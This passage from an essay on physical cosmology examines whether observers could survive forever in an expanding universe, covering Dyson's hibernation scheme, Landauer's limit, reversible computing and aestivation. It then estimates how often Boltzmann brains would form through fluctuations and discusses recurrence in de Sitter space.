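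The difficulty is getting rid of waste heat. Dyson proved that a radiator containing N electrons can give off power at most proportional to NT^3. As the temperature falls, this limit falls faster than the creature's need for power, so below a certain temperature the creature makes heat faster than it can lose it. He put that temperature at (Q/N) × 10^-12 kelvin. For humanity, with the 10^42 electrons in the Earth's biosphere, it is 10^-21 kelvin. A society that cannot cool any further uses energy at a constant rate, so it eventually exhausts any finite store.

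Dyson's solution was for a society to hibernate, thinking for a fraction g of the time and sleeping for the rest, while its radiator went on losing heat. If g falls in proportion to the temperature, the average power used falls as T^3, as does the power the radiator can emit. If the temperature falls over time as t^(-p), the average rate of thought falls as t^(-2p) and the power as t^(-3p). Over an endless future, the total number of thoughts is infinite if 2p is at most 1, and the total energy is finite if 3p is more than 1. Any p above 1/3 and up to 1/2 satisfies both conditions.

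Dyson used an exponent of 3/8 as an example. The number of moments lived then grows as t^(1/4), so when the universe is ten thousand times older, a society will have lived only ten times as many moments. A society as complex as present-day humanity could continue forever on about 6 × 10^30 joules, as much energy as the Sun radiates in a few hours.

It would also need a growing memory, or it would eventually have to erase all trace of its origins. Dyson suggested recording information in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which observers could measure to more decimal places as the universe expanded. The capacity of such a memory would grow only as the logarithm of time.

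### The objections of Krauss and Starkman

Dyson wrote two decades before astronomers discovered that the expansion is accelerating. In 2000 Krauss and Starkman argued that his plan fails in our universe and probably in any other.

They first considered the supply of energy. Under a cosmological constant, only the energy within the horizon is available. In other expanding universes, a machine that pulled in matter by gravity would have a limited reach, for the same reason that galaxy groups stop growing. A black hole that absorbed background radiation would also end with a finite mass, unless it started out heavier than everything in the visible universe. Dyson's plan already assumed a finite supply of energy, so these limits do not rule it out.

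To last forever on a finite store of energy, Dyson's society must keep getting colder. In de Sitter space the horizon's temperature does not fall, so the society's radiator cannot cool below 2.2 × 10^-30 kelvin. Each moment of the society's life then uses at least a fixed minimum of energy, and a finite store lasts for only a finite number of moments.

Krauss and Starkman's other objections apply even without a cosmological constant. A sleeping society needs an alarm clock, and a clock that obeys the scaling law has its own minimum temperature and uses energy while the society sleeps. Heat or quantum tunnelling will eventually break any clock made from a finite amount of matter, and nobody will be awake to repair it. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that a system has some chance of lasting forever if its backup capacity grows as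 the logarithm of time. But the backups would eventually need more matter than any society could collect.

The last objection is that a finite machine cannot compute forever if every computation gives off heat. Each computation would leave the machine in a state of lower energy, so it would need an infinite series of ever lower states, which a finite system does not have. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports Dyson's answer that his argument still holds if life is analog instead of digital. The book adds that hibernation fails in any case if the expansion keeps accelerating.

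### Which kinds of expansion would allow endless life

Freese and Kinney (2002), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, showed that Dyson's plan can work in an accelerating universe if the horizon keeps cooling. If dark energy's equation of state, w, stays at any constant value above −1, the expansion rate falls as 1/t, and so does the horizon temperature. Each time the universe doubles in age, the horizon's temperature halves. Dyson's example needs a drop of only 23 percent over the same period, so his society can always send its heat somewhere colder.

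They also considered dark energy in the form of a rolling field φ whose potential is proportional to 1/φ^m. The horizon temperature then falls as t^(-m/(4+m)). Dyson's plan requires the temperature to fall faster than t^(-1/3), so m must be greater than 2. With m = 1, for example, the temperature falls only as t^(-1/5), and the total energy needed is infinite.

Freese and Kinney answered the ladder argument too. As the horizon grows, longer waves with lower energies can fit inside it, so the ladder keeps gaining lower rungs. They called this answer speculative and doubted that such a system still counts as finite. Even if the answer works, memory stays finite, so they concluded that life might be immortal but no individual could be.

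Barrow and Hervik (2003), in *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, looked for a source of energy that would never run out. They considered universes that expand faster in some directions than in others because very long gravitational waves run through them. Light cools more when it travels in the directions of faster expansion, and an engine can run on the resulting temperature difference. Usually the unevenness fades too quickly for the engine to keep running. But in an open universe, where space has negative curvature, the unevenness can remain a constant fraction of the expansion rate. The engine could then power an unlimited amount of information processing, even if its efficiency slowly fell towards zero.

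Barrow and Hervik's proposal requires space to be infinite and the expansion not to keep accelerating. Freese and Kinney's societies could survive acceleration as long as the horizon cooled fast enough. A cosmological constant rules out both proposals because it fixes the horizon temperature and smooths out the expansion exponentially fast.

A collapsing universe would not help either, at least under Dyson's scaling law. Life could think faster as the universe heated up, but Dyson found that it would need infinite energy to live even a finite number of moments before the end. Premise 2 therefore depends heavily on premise 1. If dark energy fades to zero instead of settling at a positive value, it is not clear that the number of ordinary observers must be finite.

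### The cost of erasing a bit

In a universe with a cosmological constant, we can calculate the limit without assuming anything about biology. A bit of memory is either 0 or 1. Erasing it sets it to 0 whatever it was before, which halves the number of states it could be in and lowers its entropy by k ln 2. By the second law, entropy elsewhere must rise by at least as much. If that entropy goes into surroundings at temperature T, they receive at least kT ln 2 of heat. This minimum is called Landauer's limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer, who derived it in 1961.

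At the horizon temperature, erasing one bit takes about 2 × 10^-53 joules. A galaxy group of 10^12 solar masses has a mass-energy (mc^2) of 1.8 × 10^59 joules. If observers could convert all of it, including the dark matter, they could perform about 10^112 erasures.

With Dyson's figure of 10^23 bits per moment, that is enough for 10^89 moments of human experience. Everyone who has ever lived has had about 10^20 between them. Under the scaling law, though, a moment that lasts a second for us would take 4 × 10^24 years at the horizon temperature. By this limit, Carroll's upper figure for the number of ordinary observers was also very generous. He allowed 10^100 for each star, but the mass-energy of the Sun is enough for only about 10^100 erasures, or one per observer.

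Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated how much energy a civilisation could gain from matter farther away. It would send out machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Beams from more than halfway to the horizon would never arrive, so the civilisation could draw on only an eighth of the volume within the horizon. The expansion of the universe would weaken the remaining beams, reducing the total energy by another factor of eight. The civilisation would receive 3.5 × 10^67 joules, enough to process about 10^120 bits. That is roughly 2^400, so computers that doubled in power every 18 months would reach the limit in only 600 years.

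### Whether reversible computing escapes the limit

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer loses information. An adding machine that turns 2 and 3 into 5 loses some, because 5 could also have come from 1 and 4. If it keeps the 2 as well as the 5, anyone can recover the 3, and there is no minimum amount of energy the step must use. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can work this way. The computer stores every intermediate result, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards, clearing its memory by undoing each step rather than erasing the results.

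The method still needs blank memory for the answers, and real machines also produce entropy through friction and errors. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) describes a kind of friction that produces less entropy the more slowly the machine runs. But a slower machine has more time to make errors at each step, and correcting an error means erasing a bit, which also produces entropy. Suppose that a step of duration τ produces entropy a/τ from friction and bτ from errors, where a and b are constants. The total has a minimum of 2√(ab), at τ = √(a/b). Unless errors stop altogether, every step produces at least this much entropy, so a finite supply of fuel again allows only a finite number of steps.

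Errors will never stop completely. Cold reduces those caused by heat, but atoms also tunnel from place to place. Dyson estimated that over 10^65 years, even a rock at absolute zero flows like a liquid. Observers could make errors very rare by building each bit from a large amount of matter, which would let them have many more thoughts. If a civilisation needed only one correction every 10^100 years, its 10^112 erasures would last 10^212 years. That is still a tiny fraction of the 10^(10^66) years Carroll requires for a Boltzmann brain problem.

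Even a perfect machine would eventually run out of new thoughts, because its memory is finite. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, discuss a limit on memory. A computer of size D that operates at energies up to E can have N different states, where ln N is at most about ED/(ħc). For a computer with the mass-energy of our galaxy group and a width of a million light-years, ln N is about 10^107. A closed machine that follows fixed rules must return to an earlier state after at most N steps, and from then on it repeats itself exactly. A machine with three bits, for example, has eight states and must repeat within eight steps. In a reversible machine, each state also has only one possible predecessor, so the first state to recur is the starting state.

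Krauss and Starkman doubt that such endless reshuffling counts as life. But premise 2 concerns the number of observers, not the variety of their thoughts. A machine that replayed the same lives forever would produce infinitely many ordinary observers, if each replay counted as a new one. The argument from finitely many states is therefore not enough to support the premise, which relies on the fact that real machines make errors and wear out.

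### Whether to wait for the cold

If erasing information takes less energy at lower temperatures, a civilisation might be able to compute more by saving its energy until the universe is colder. Sandberg and colleagues proposed that we see no aliens because early civilisations have taken control of large regions and are now "aestivating", as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. Once the microwave background has cooled below the horizon temperature, more than a trillion years from now, a joule will be enough for 10^30 times as many erasures as it is today. The mass-energy of the Earth could then power more computation than that of the whole observable universe could now.

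A civilisation's own waste heat makes the full gain hard to reach. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a civilisation with a radius of 160 million light-years would stay at about 3 × 10^-11 kelvin if it used one watt, about 10^19 times the horizon temperature. To run near 10^-30 kelvin, it could use only about 10^-75 watts. It could then perform only one erasure every 10^17 years, and the energy from a supercluster's worth of ordinary matter would last about 10^130 years, longer than the largest black holes will last. They consider 10^-8 kelvin more realistic.

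| Energy spent | Temperature (kelvin) | Erasures |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy group of 10^12 suns | 2.7 (today's background) | 10^82 |
| Galaxy group of 10^12 suns | 2.2 × 10^-30 | 10^112 |
| Ordinary matter of a supercluster, 10^15 suns | 10^-8 | 10^93 |
| Ordinary matter of a supercluster, 10^15 suns | 10^-30 | 10^115 |
| All the energy a civilisation could collect | 3 × 10^-30 | 10^120 |

Bennett and colleagues accept that erasing memory into the background takes less energy as the background cools, but argue that a civilisation need not use the background. In their view the basic resource is negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of memory at any temperature. For example, an ideal engine running between a hot tank of water and a cold one can power the erasures and put the unwanted entropy into the cold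 tank, until both tanks reach the same temperature. The universe is now full of such differences. A civilisation that used them reversibly, and let nothing leak into the background, would lose none of the benefit that a colder background would later bring.

Waiting helps only when all the matter within reach has come to a single temperature. The one difference left is then between that matter and the cooling sky. Suppose that the matter has temperature M, the sky has temperature T, and the matter's heat capacity is C. An ideal engine can pay for

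C/(k ln 2) × (M/T − 1 − ln(M/T))

erasures before the matter is as cold as the sky. If the civilisation waits until the sky is a thousand times colder than the matter, the second bracket is 992. If it instead runs the engine each time the sky cools slightly, it gets almost nothing. Halving the size of the temperature steps doubles their number but gives only a quarter as many erasures per step, so the total shrinks towards zero.

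The objection is convincing as thermodynamics, and it removes the main reason for aliens to be asleep now, but it does not raise the limit on how many bits they could erase. Each erasure today uses up one bit of negentropy that would otherwise be available later, so a civilisation can make about 10^112 erasures whether it starts early or late. Bennett and colleagues also warn that both sides' models leave out complications of the real far future, such as how slowly matter would exchange heat with an almost empty sky.

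### More fuel, and work from the expansion

A civilisation could increase its energy supply by collecting stars before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, suggests surrounding stars with structures that capture their light and using this energy to propel them towards the civilisation. The method works best for stars of between 0.2 and 1 solar masses, and could collect stars from as far as several tens of megaparsecs away. It might increase the available energy several thousand times, which would raise the number of possible erasures from 10^112 to nearly 10^116.

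Observers could also use a cable to draw energy from the expansion, which never stops, but this would use up matter. A winch would slowly let out the cable into de Sitter space. The expansion would pull on the cable, more strongly the farther out it reached, and the moving cable would turn a turbine. MacLaurin (2019) calculates in *Cosmic cable* that if the cable's far end is at distance r and the horizon is at distance R, each kilogram let out provides a fraction 1 − √(1 − r^2/R^2) of its mass-energy. That is 13 percent for a cable reaching halfway to the horizon, and almost 100 percent for one that reaches nearly all the way. Because the cable is lost to space as it goes, it is a kind of fuel, and the figure of 10^112 erasures already assumes that observers can turn all their matter into energy.

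Physicists disagree about whether other versions could do better. The astronomer Edward Harrison proposed attaching strings to distant galaxies as they recede, and claimed that this would produce energy from nothing. The physicist Paul Davies analysed a way to mine energy from de Sitter space and concluded that the energy would not come from nothing. *Energy Emission by Quantum Systems in an Expanding FRW Metric* notes that there is no consensus, partly because whether energy is conserved over cosmic distances is an open question. But Harrison's scheme needs a continuing supply of receding bodies, and under a cosmological constant they all eventually pass out of reach.

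### New universes

The remaining proposal is to make another universe. *From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman, 2018) traces this idea to the 1980s. It relies on inflation, the extremely rapid expansion that most cosmologists think our universe went through at the start. A tiny region with enough vacuum energy could inflate into a space of its own without taking up room in ours. From outside it would look like a miniature black hole, and it would soon lose all contact with us.

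The main obstacle to making a new universe is that, according to general relativity, a region large enough to inflate has to begin in a singularity, where density is infinite, unless it contains matter with negative energy. Edward Farhi, Alan Guth and Jemal Guven proposed in 1990 that a smaller region, which would normally collapse, might reach the necessary size by quantum tunnelling. *Child Universes in the Laboratory* (Ansoldi and Guendelman, 2006) still lists the properties of this tunnelling among the open issues. Moving into the new universe would be harder than making it, because travellers would have to cross a wormhole, a passage between two regions of space. Nobody has observed a wormhole, and keeping one open would also take negative energy, in far larger amounts than any experiment has produced.

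A civilisation might settle for sending a message to the inhabitants of a new region, who could add to it and pass it on. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* considers an endless tree of civilisations linked in this way. The size of the message is limited, so the number of possible messages is finite and the shared knowledge eventually stops growing, although new civilisations continue to appear.

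Such a tree would not contradict premise 2, which is about the observers in one comoving volume, who would still run out of free energy. But it would add ordinary observers elsewhere without limit, so comparing them with fluctuation observers would mean comparing two infinite numbers.

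## Fluctuation observers: what they are and how rarely they form

Once ordinary observers have run out of free energy, new observers could appear only through chance fluctuations. According to premise 3, this happens at a rate above zero. Physicists estimate the rate from the drop in entropy that a fluctuation requires. The reasoning goes back to Boltzmann, who wondered whether the whole visible world was a fluctuation.

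### The Boltzmann-Schuetz hypothesis

In 1895 Boltzmann published an idea that he credited to his old assistant, a Dr Schuetz. If the universe as a whole is at equilibrium and is large enough, some regions the size of our galaxy will still be far from equilibrium at any given time. On this view, we live in one of those regions because nothing could live anywhere else.

Entropy falls while such a region forms and rises while it dissolves. Boltzmann suggested that creatures in either phase would call the direction of lower entropy the past, so all of them would find that entropy increases with time. Ćirković, in *Anthropic Fluctuations vs. Weak Anthropic Principle*, notes that Boltzmann preferred a different explanation, in which the universe started in a very improbable state. This is close to the modern view.

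A much smaller fluctuation would be enough to produce observers, which is a problem for the hypothesis. Carroll recounts that Arthur Eddington pointed this out in 1931, arguing that if the world is a fluctuation and contains mathematical physicists, it should be as disordered as their existence allows. Richard Feynman later added that we should then find disorder whenever we look at a new part of the sky, whereas astronomers keep finding more order.

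In 1939 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker applied the same reasoning to the past. It takes a smaller fluctuation to produce the present world, including its fossils and old books, than to produce the low-entropy past that they seem to record. *The Thermodynamic Arrow* gives the example of Shakespeare's plays. If Boltzmann and Schuetz were right, the texts would be far more likely to come from a recent fluctuation than from a poet who lived four hundred years ago.

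Ćirković partly defends the hypothesis, arguing that nobody knows how small a fluctuation could produce life. The minimum size might depend on the properties of space on the largest scales. *The Thermodynamical Arrow of Time* also treats the usual dismissal as premature. Ćirković's argument weakens Feynman's objection but not von Weizsäcker's, because a fluctuation could still produce the evidence of a large universe without the universe itself. Ćirković accepts that most of our evidence about the cosmos would then be false.

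In 2004 Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo took the objection to its extreme case, in which a fluctuation only has to produce an observer. The most likely such fluctuation is the smallest one that can do so, perhaps a lone brain surrounded by equilibrium.

### How rarely a lasting brain forms

As with the gas in the box, a drop of S in entropy has a probability of order e^(-S). An object of mass M lowers the horizon's entropy by Mc^2/(kT), where T is the horizon temperature. For a one-kilogram brain, Mc^2 is 9 × 10^16 joules and kT is 3 × 10^-53 joules, so the drop is 3 × 10^69. The brain's own entropy should be subtracted from this, but it is negligible. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* gives an upper limit of about three units per proton or neutron, or 2 × 10^27 in all.

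Lasting brains therefore form at a rate of about e^(-3 × 10^69) per unit of volume and time. *Properties of the scale factor measure* (2008) gives the number that multiplies this exponential, which is about four if we measure distances in horizon radii and time in e-folds. Its exact value hardly matters, because measuring time in seconds instead would change the exponent by only 41.

The exponent is so large because the horizon is so cold. Forming a single proton lowers the entropy by 5 × 10^42 units, and a kilogram contains 6 × 10^26 protons and neutrons.

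Larger objects are rarer still. The exponent is about 2 × 10^94 for a planet like the Earth and 6 × 10^111 for a galaxy of 10^12 solar masses. *Evidence for a bound on the lifetime of de Sitter space* (Freivogel and Lippert, 2008) gives a rougher figure of 10^92 for the Earth. Lone brains are more common than fluctuated planets by a factor of about e^(2 × 10^94), so they would far outnumber the people on such planets even if each planet held ten billion (about e^23).

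Carroll argues that evolution is much more likely than chance to make a brain on Earth, which is already far from equilibrium, but not in a universe at equilibrium. There, a fluctuation would first have to produce a planet and its source of free energy, which is much less likely than producing the brain directly.

A lasting brain would usually form gradually, not in a flash. Most fluctuations look statistically the same forwards and backwards in time, so a brain would typically form by the reverse of the process that later destroys it. If brains in empty space freeze quickly and then slowly fall apart, new ones would slowly assemble from cold pieces and then quickly warm up.

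The same calculation gives Carroll's waiting time of 10^(10^66) years for one brain to form in a region the size of the observable universe. He assumes that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10^23 protons and neutrons, which weigh about one gram. The exponent is therefore a thousandth of the one for a kilogram, or 3 × 10^66. Since e^(3 × 10^66) is about 10^(1.3 × 10^66), the wait is roughly 10^(10^66) years, and the unit of time again makes no practical difference.

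### Brains that exist for a moment

In *Return of the Boltzmann Brains* (2006), Page proposes "brief brains", which arise as vacuum fluctuations and disappear almost at once. They would be much more common than brains that form by thermal fluctuation.

*Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?* (Davenport and Olum, 2010) compares empty space to two linked oscillators, such as weights joined by a spring. Even when the pair is in its lowest energy state, neither oscillator has a definite state of its own. The pair's state is a sum of terms, and in some of them both oscillators are excited. Similarly, the vacuum is a sum over every possible state of a region, each paired with a matching state of everything outside it. In some of these terms, the region contains a brain with exactly your present thoughts. If the size of a term gives the probability that its contents exist, such brains occur.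 *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum* (2015) argues that nothing actually happens in such a vacuum state.

In *The Lifetime of the Universe*, Page first estimated the probability that a fluctuation produces a brain. He multiplied the brain's energy by the time it must last and divided by ħ to get the size of the negative exponent. For a one-kilogram brain that lasts a tenth of a second, the result is about 10^50, which gives a probability of about e^(−10^50).

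He later decided that this asked for too much, as he explains in *Is Our Universe Decaying at an Astronomical Rate?* (2006). A vacuum fluctuation produces equal amounts of matter and antimatter, and he now required only that the brain be separated from its antimatter by its own width, about 30 centimetres. The exponent is then

(1 kg) × c × (0.3 m)/ħ, or about 10^42.

The exponents 10^42 and 3 × 10^69 differ because the energy has to exist for different lengths of time. The thermal exponent can also be written as an energy multiplied by a time and divided by ħ, where the time is 2π/H, or 110 billion years. For a momentary brain, the time is one nanosecond, which is how long light takes to travel 30 centimetres. By these formulas, a brain that exists for a moment is more likely to form than a single proton that lasts.

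A lasting brain adds real energy to its surroundings. Even if it soon dies, its matter remains and can emit signals. A momentary brain leaves nothing behind and can't send a lasting signal, because the vacuum as a whole never changes. Momentary brains also don't depend on the heat of the horizon, and Davenport and Olum point out that they would be just as common in an empty universe at absolute zero.

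### Why any rate above zero is enough

Carroll compares two imaginary universes, each about the size of the one we can observe. One lasts for 10^18 seconds, about twice the present age of our universe. Its volume in cubic centimetres times its lifetime in seconds is 10^96. At a rate of e^(-10^66) fluctuated brains per cubic centimetre per second, it almost certainly never contains one. The other lasts for e^(10^122) seconds, roughly the recurrence time, after which a system with finitely many states returns close to an earlier one. It produces about e^(10^122 − 10^66) brains, and the 10^66 in that exponent is negligible next to 10^122. Carroll concludes that fluctuation observers are nearly always either almost absent or an overwhelming majority.

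Freivogel and Lippert get a similar result for whole planets. If our vacuum lasted for the recurrence time, a single causal patch would produce about e^(10^123) Earths by fluctuation, compared with about 10^22 ordinary ones.

In a comoving volume, which keeps growing, the wait is far shorter, at about B/3 e-folds for a rate of e^(-B).

| What forms | Mass | Exponent B | Wait in a comoving volume (years) | Wait in one causal patch (years) |
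|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary brain | 1 kg | 10^42 | 6 × 10^51 | 10^(4 × 10^41) |
| Lasting brain, Carroll's minimum | 1 gram | 3 × 10^66 | 2 × 10^76 | 10^(1.3 × 10^66) |
| Lasting human brain | 1 kg | 3 × 10^69 | 2 × 10^79 | 10^(1.3 × 10^69) |
| Planet like the Earth | 6 × 10^24 kg | 2 × 10^94 | 10^104 | 10^(8 × 10^93) |
| Galaxy | 10^12 suns | 6 × 10^111 | 3 × 10^121 | 10^(3 × 10^111) |

Fluctuation observers outnumber ordinary ones soon after the first brain forms in a comoving volume. Carroll's most generous figure for ordinary observers is 10^124, or about e^286. To produce that many brains, the volume must expand by 95 more e-folds, which takes 1.7 trillion years. Doubling the number of ordinary observers would delay the point at which they are outnumbered by only four billion years.

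Fluctuated brains could therefore be the majority of observers well before the largest black holes evaporate, after about 10^100 years. By then, nearly all of the comoving volume will be empty space, far from any galaxy.

A smaller rate only lengthens the wait. Doubling B, for example, doubles the time needed in a comoving volume. So if time is unlimited, any rate above zero is enough. If space is infinite, there are infinitely many observers of both kinds, and counting within a comoving volume is only one of several ways to compare them.

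### What counts as an observer

These waits depend on how much a fluctuation must produce to count as an observer. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* describes a "minimal" case, a brain that shares the memories and thoughts of an ordinary observer and survives for about a second, long enough to make one more observation.

A millisecond is probably too short for a brain to observe anything. Nerve cells typically fire 10 to 100 times a second, so most would not fire even once. The brain would contain memories but have no time to recall them. Page's exponent of 10^42 is based on an even shorter time, since it assumes that a brain in the right state for about a nanosecond can have a conscious perception. We can't determine from physics whether that is true. But stricter requirements do not make momentary brains as rare as lasting ones. Page's earlier formula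 gives an exponent of about 10^48 for a millisecond and 10^51 for a second, both far below 3 × 10^69.

A brain with a life-support system could think for longer. For a person in a spacesuit, with a total mass of 100 kilograms, the exponent is 3 × 10^71, a hundred times that of the brain alone. After an hour, this person would have an hour of accurate memories and decades of false ones. The false memories would feel just as real, because remembering depends only on the present state of the brain. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* adds that most fluctuated brains would not have such orderly memories or perceptions. Of those that seemed to remember seeing galaxies, very few would have seen any.

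Some physicists doubt that such a brain would work. *Entropy and initial conditions in cosmology* suggests that it might need the subtle correlations with the rest of the universe that an ordinary brain acquires through its history. A brain that matches an ordinary one particle by particle seems unlikely to need them, because as far as we know, what a physical system does next depends only on its present state and surroundings, whatever its history.

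A computer that imitates a human mind might be much lighter than a brain. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* estimates that the imitation would take about 10^16 bits of information, based on the brain's 10^14 connections between nerve cells. If the computer could store one bit per carbon atom, its memory would weigh only 0.2 micrograms, and the exponent would be 6 × 10^59. The theoretical limit on storing information would allow a device 20 centimetres wide to have a mass of only a few hydrogen atoms and an exponent of about 10^43, but no realistic device is known to come close to that limit. The wiring, or the information needed to build the machine, might also take much more than 10^16 bits.

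This case also assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. Page finds that highly implausible and compares it to the belief of some Pacific islanders after the Second World War that building airfields and control towers would bring back the cargo planes. If he is right, the computer would have memories in the sense that any hard drive does, but no experiences.

A galaxy produced by a fluctuation is the hardest case to classify. *Entropy and initial conditions in cosmology* reports that, judging from simulations, a region about 33 million light-years across would evolve much as our own surroundings did for 10 to 15 billion years, even with nothing outside it. If a fluctuation produced such a region as a cloud of gas, the gas could form stars and planets, and life could evolve. The inhabitants would have reliable memories and real fossils. They would differ from us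 mainly in that their telescopes would show only empty space beyond their own region.

However, a fluctuation is more likely to produce a finished galaxy than the gas from which one could form. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has an entropy of about 2 × 10^90, which a gas cloud with the galaxy's total mass would lack. The finished galaxy therefore requires a smaller drop in entropy and is more likely by a factor of about e^(2 × 10^90). Most fluctuated galaxies with civilisations would therefore have formed already complete, containing fossils of animals that never lived.

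*Properties of the scale factor measure* defines Boltzmann brains as observers that arise from local violations of the second law. Freivogel and Lippert use the same broad definition, which includes people who evolved in a fluctuated galaxy. For questions about knowledge, it seems more natural to group those people with ordinary observers, since their memories record a real past. The choice hardly affects the totals, because lone brains are far more common.

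### Gott's test for intelligence

Gott (2008) argues in *Boltzmann Brains* that fluctuated brains should not count as intelligent observers because they would fail the Turing test. In this test, a questioner tries to tell from written answers whether a human or a machine is responding. Suppose a fluctuated brain has answered 20 questions sensibly. Brains that can answer 21 are exponentially rarer, so this one will probably vanish or talk nonsense when the next question comes. The same is true however many questions it has already answered.

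Gott also applies the idea to himself. He counts to ten, finds that he still exists, and infers that he is an ordinary observer, since nearly all brains formed by fluctuations with his memories would have disappeared before he finished.

The Turing test is a poor way to decide who counts as an observer. A person who dies after answering twenty questions was still intelligent while answering them. People on a planet formed by a fluctuation could keep answering for years, though such planets are very rare. Counting to ten is not a reliable test either, because a brain could form with a false memory of having just counted to ten.

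Gott's objection is strongest against momentary brains, which cannot answer questions because they cannot send lasting signals. Davenport and Olum take this seriously, since thoughts that never affect anything might seem not to matter. But they point out that the same would be true of a person in a perfectly sealed box, whom we would still count as an observer. They also imagine a "Boltzmann Descartes", a momentary brain whose thought "I think, therefore I am" would have to be wrong if we did not count it as an observer.

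Davenport and Olum illustrate the difficulty with 1,000 computers, each of which simulates human thought and then runs backwards until no trace of the computation remains. Each computer starts if a single electron takes one of two paths, and quantum mechanics gives no definite answer as to which path it took. There are also ten ordinary computers that simulate human thought. Suppose you know that you are one of the 1,010. If the reversed computations count, the odds are 100 to 1 that you are one of them; otherwise, you are certainly one of the ordinary ten. To work out which you are, you would have to decide whether a computation took place, a question that physics seems to leave unanswered. Davenport and Olum find neither counting nor excluding momentary brains entirely satisfactory.

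Whether momentary brains count as observers affects which kinds of dark energy lead to a Boltzmann brain problem. Dark energy that fades to zero could avoid the problem if only lasting brains count, because the horizon would keep cooling and thermal fluctuations would die out. But momentary brains, if they also count, would keep forming in the empty space that remained.

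## Whether de Sitter space fluctuates at all

Physicists estimate how often brains form by treating empty de Sitter space like a warm gas, whose molecules keep moving even at equilibrium and eventually fall into every possible arrangement. Premise 3 depends on this comparison. In 2002 Lisa Dyson and colleagues argued that the comparison holds if a causal patch is a closed quantum system with finite entropy. Other physicists reply that the quantum vacuum never changes, so nothing can form in it.

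### The recurrence theorem

The 2002 argument starts from three assumptions:

- Dark energy is a true cosmological constant.
- A causal patch is a closed quantum system whose entropy never exceeds that of its empty horizon.
- The patch evolves unitarily, which means that different quantum states always stay different and no information disappears.

Dyson and colleagues treat the patch as closed even though galaxies keep crossing its horizon. They rely on horizon complementarity, a principle from the study of black holes. Many theorists think that an observer outside a black hole can treat everything that falls in as if it stayed at the horizon and later came back out as radiation. Applied to de Sitter space, the principle implies that, for an observer inside the patch, whatever leaves it remains stored on the horizon and can eventually return.

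If the entropy is finite, the patch must have separate energy levels, with only finitely many below any given energy. The state of the patch is a combination of these levels. Each level's share stays fixed over time, while its phase turns at a steady rate, like the hand of a clock. If three hands turn at unrelated speeds, each spends 1 percent of its time in a chosen hundredth of the dial, so all three are in their chosen places together about a millionth of the time, and this keeps happening. According to the quantum recurrence theorem, the state of any system with separate energy levels likewise returns again and again as close as we like to an earlier one.

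*Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* estimates that the wait for a full return grows exponentially with the number of states, which is itself about e^(10^122). A return to the same large-scale conditions comes much sooner, because most of the details can differ. The wait for a state of entropy S' is about e^(S − S'), where S is the entropy at equilibrium. Dyson and colleagues round S to 10^120 and consider states with far less entropy, so their recurrence time is about e^(10^120), whatever the unit of time. They suggest that such times should not be dismissed as unphysical.

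### Worlds with miraculous pasts

A patch that fluctuates forever will sometimes enter a smooth state of very low entropy and start to inflate, as our universe probably did. Stars and ordinary observers would follow, and then another heat death. Such fluctuations are a poor explanation for our low-entropy past, because the patch would produce worlds like ours much more often in other ways.

Dyson and colleagues put the entropy at the start of inflation at about 10^10 and that of the matter we observe today at about 10^100. So about e^(10^100) microscopic arrangements look like our world on the large scale. Under unitary evolution, each starting arrangement leads to exactly one later arrangement. Inflation has only e^(10^10) starting arrangements, so it can account for only e^(10^10) of the arrangements that look like ours, a fraction of about e^(−10^100).

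The others also have pasts, which we could in principle find by running the laws of physics backwards until everything dissolved into equilibrium. In the forward direction, stray heat and particles would come together to form old stars, fossils and light already on its way to us. Disturbing a few particles at the beginning would prevent all of it. Each such history requires an extraordinary coincidence, but together they vastly outnumber the orderly ones.

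Worlds that differ from ours but could still support life would be more common still. One example is a world almost identical to ours but with the microwave background at 10 kelvin instead of 2.7. Turning about 3 percent of all matter into radiation would supply the energy. The entropy of radiation grows as the cube of its temperature, so the background would have about 50 times its present entropy of 5 × 10^89. The patch would therefore produce such worlds about e^(2 × 10^91) times as often as worlds with our background temperature. Astronomers there could not explain the fragile nuclei all around them, because the expansion, traced back, would imply an early universe too hot for those nuclei to survive. In our universe, by contrast, the background temperature and the amounts of the light elements fit a single orderly history.

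Dyson and colleagues considered several ways to avoid this problem. An outside agent might have set up the first low-entropy state, but later recurrences would still produce mostly miraculous worlds. The patch might somehow avoid most of its available states, though they thought this very unlikely. They concluded that perhaps we do not live in a universe with a true cosmological constant, which means giving up premise 1.

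### Whether inflation is the easier fluctuation

Albrecht and Sorbo, in *Can the universe afford inflation?*, accept that de Sitter space is a fluctuating equilibrium but calculate the chance of inflation differently. They compare two rare events in a large box of radiation at room temperature. In the first, the radiation from one cubic centimetre squeezes into a cubic millimetre, and in the second, the radiation from two cubic centimetres does. The squeezed region has more entropy in the second event, but that event is rarer by a factor of e^(5 × 10^8) because the probability depends on the entropy of the whole box, and more of the box is taken out of equilibrium.

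The same choice arises when a small region of de Sitter space starts to inflate. Dyson and colleagues (2002) treat the inflating region as the entire universe, since an observer inside it has a horizon and can reach nothing beyond. The total entropy then falls from 10^120 to 10^10, and a universe like ours is about e^(10^85) times more likely to form without inflation than with it. Albrecht and Sorbo also count the surrounding de Sitter space, which stays almost at equilibrium. The entropy then falls much less, and a universe like ours is about e^(6 × 10^103) times more likely to form with inflation than without it.

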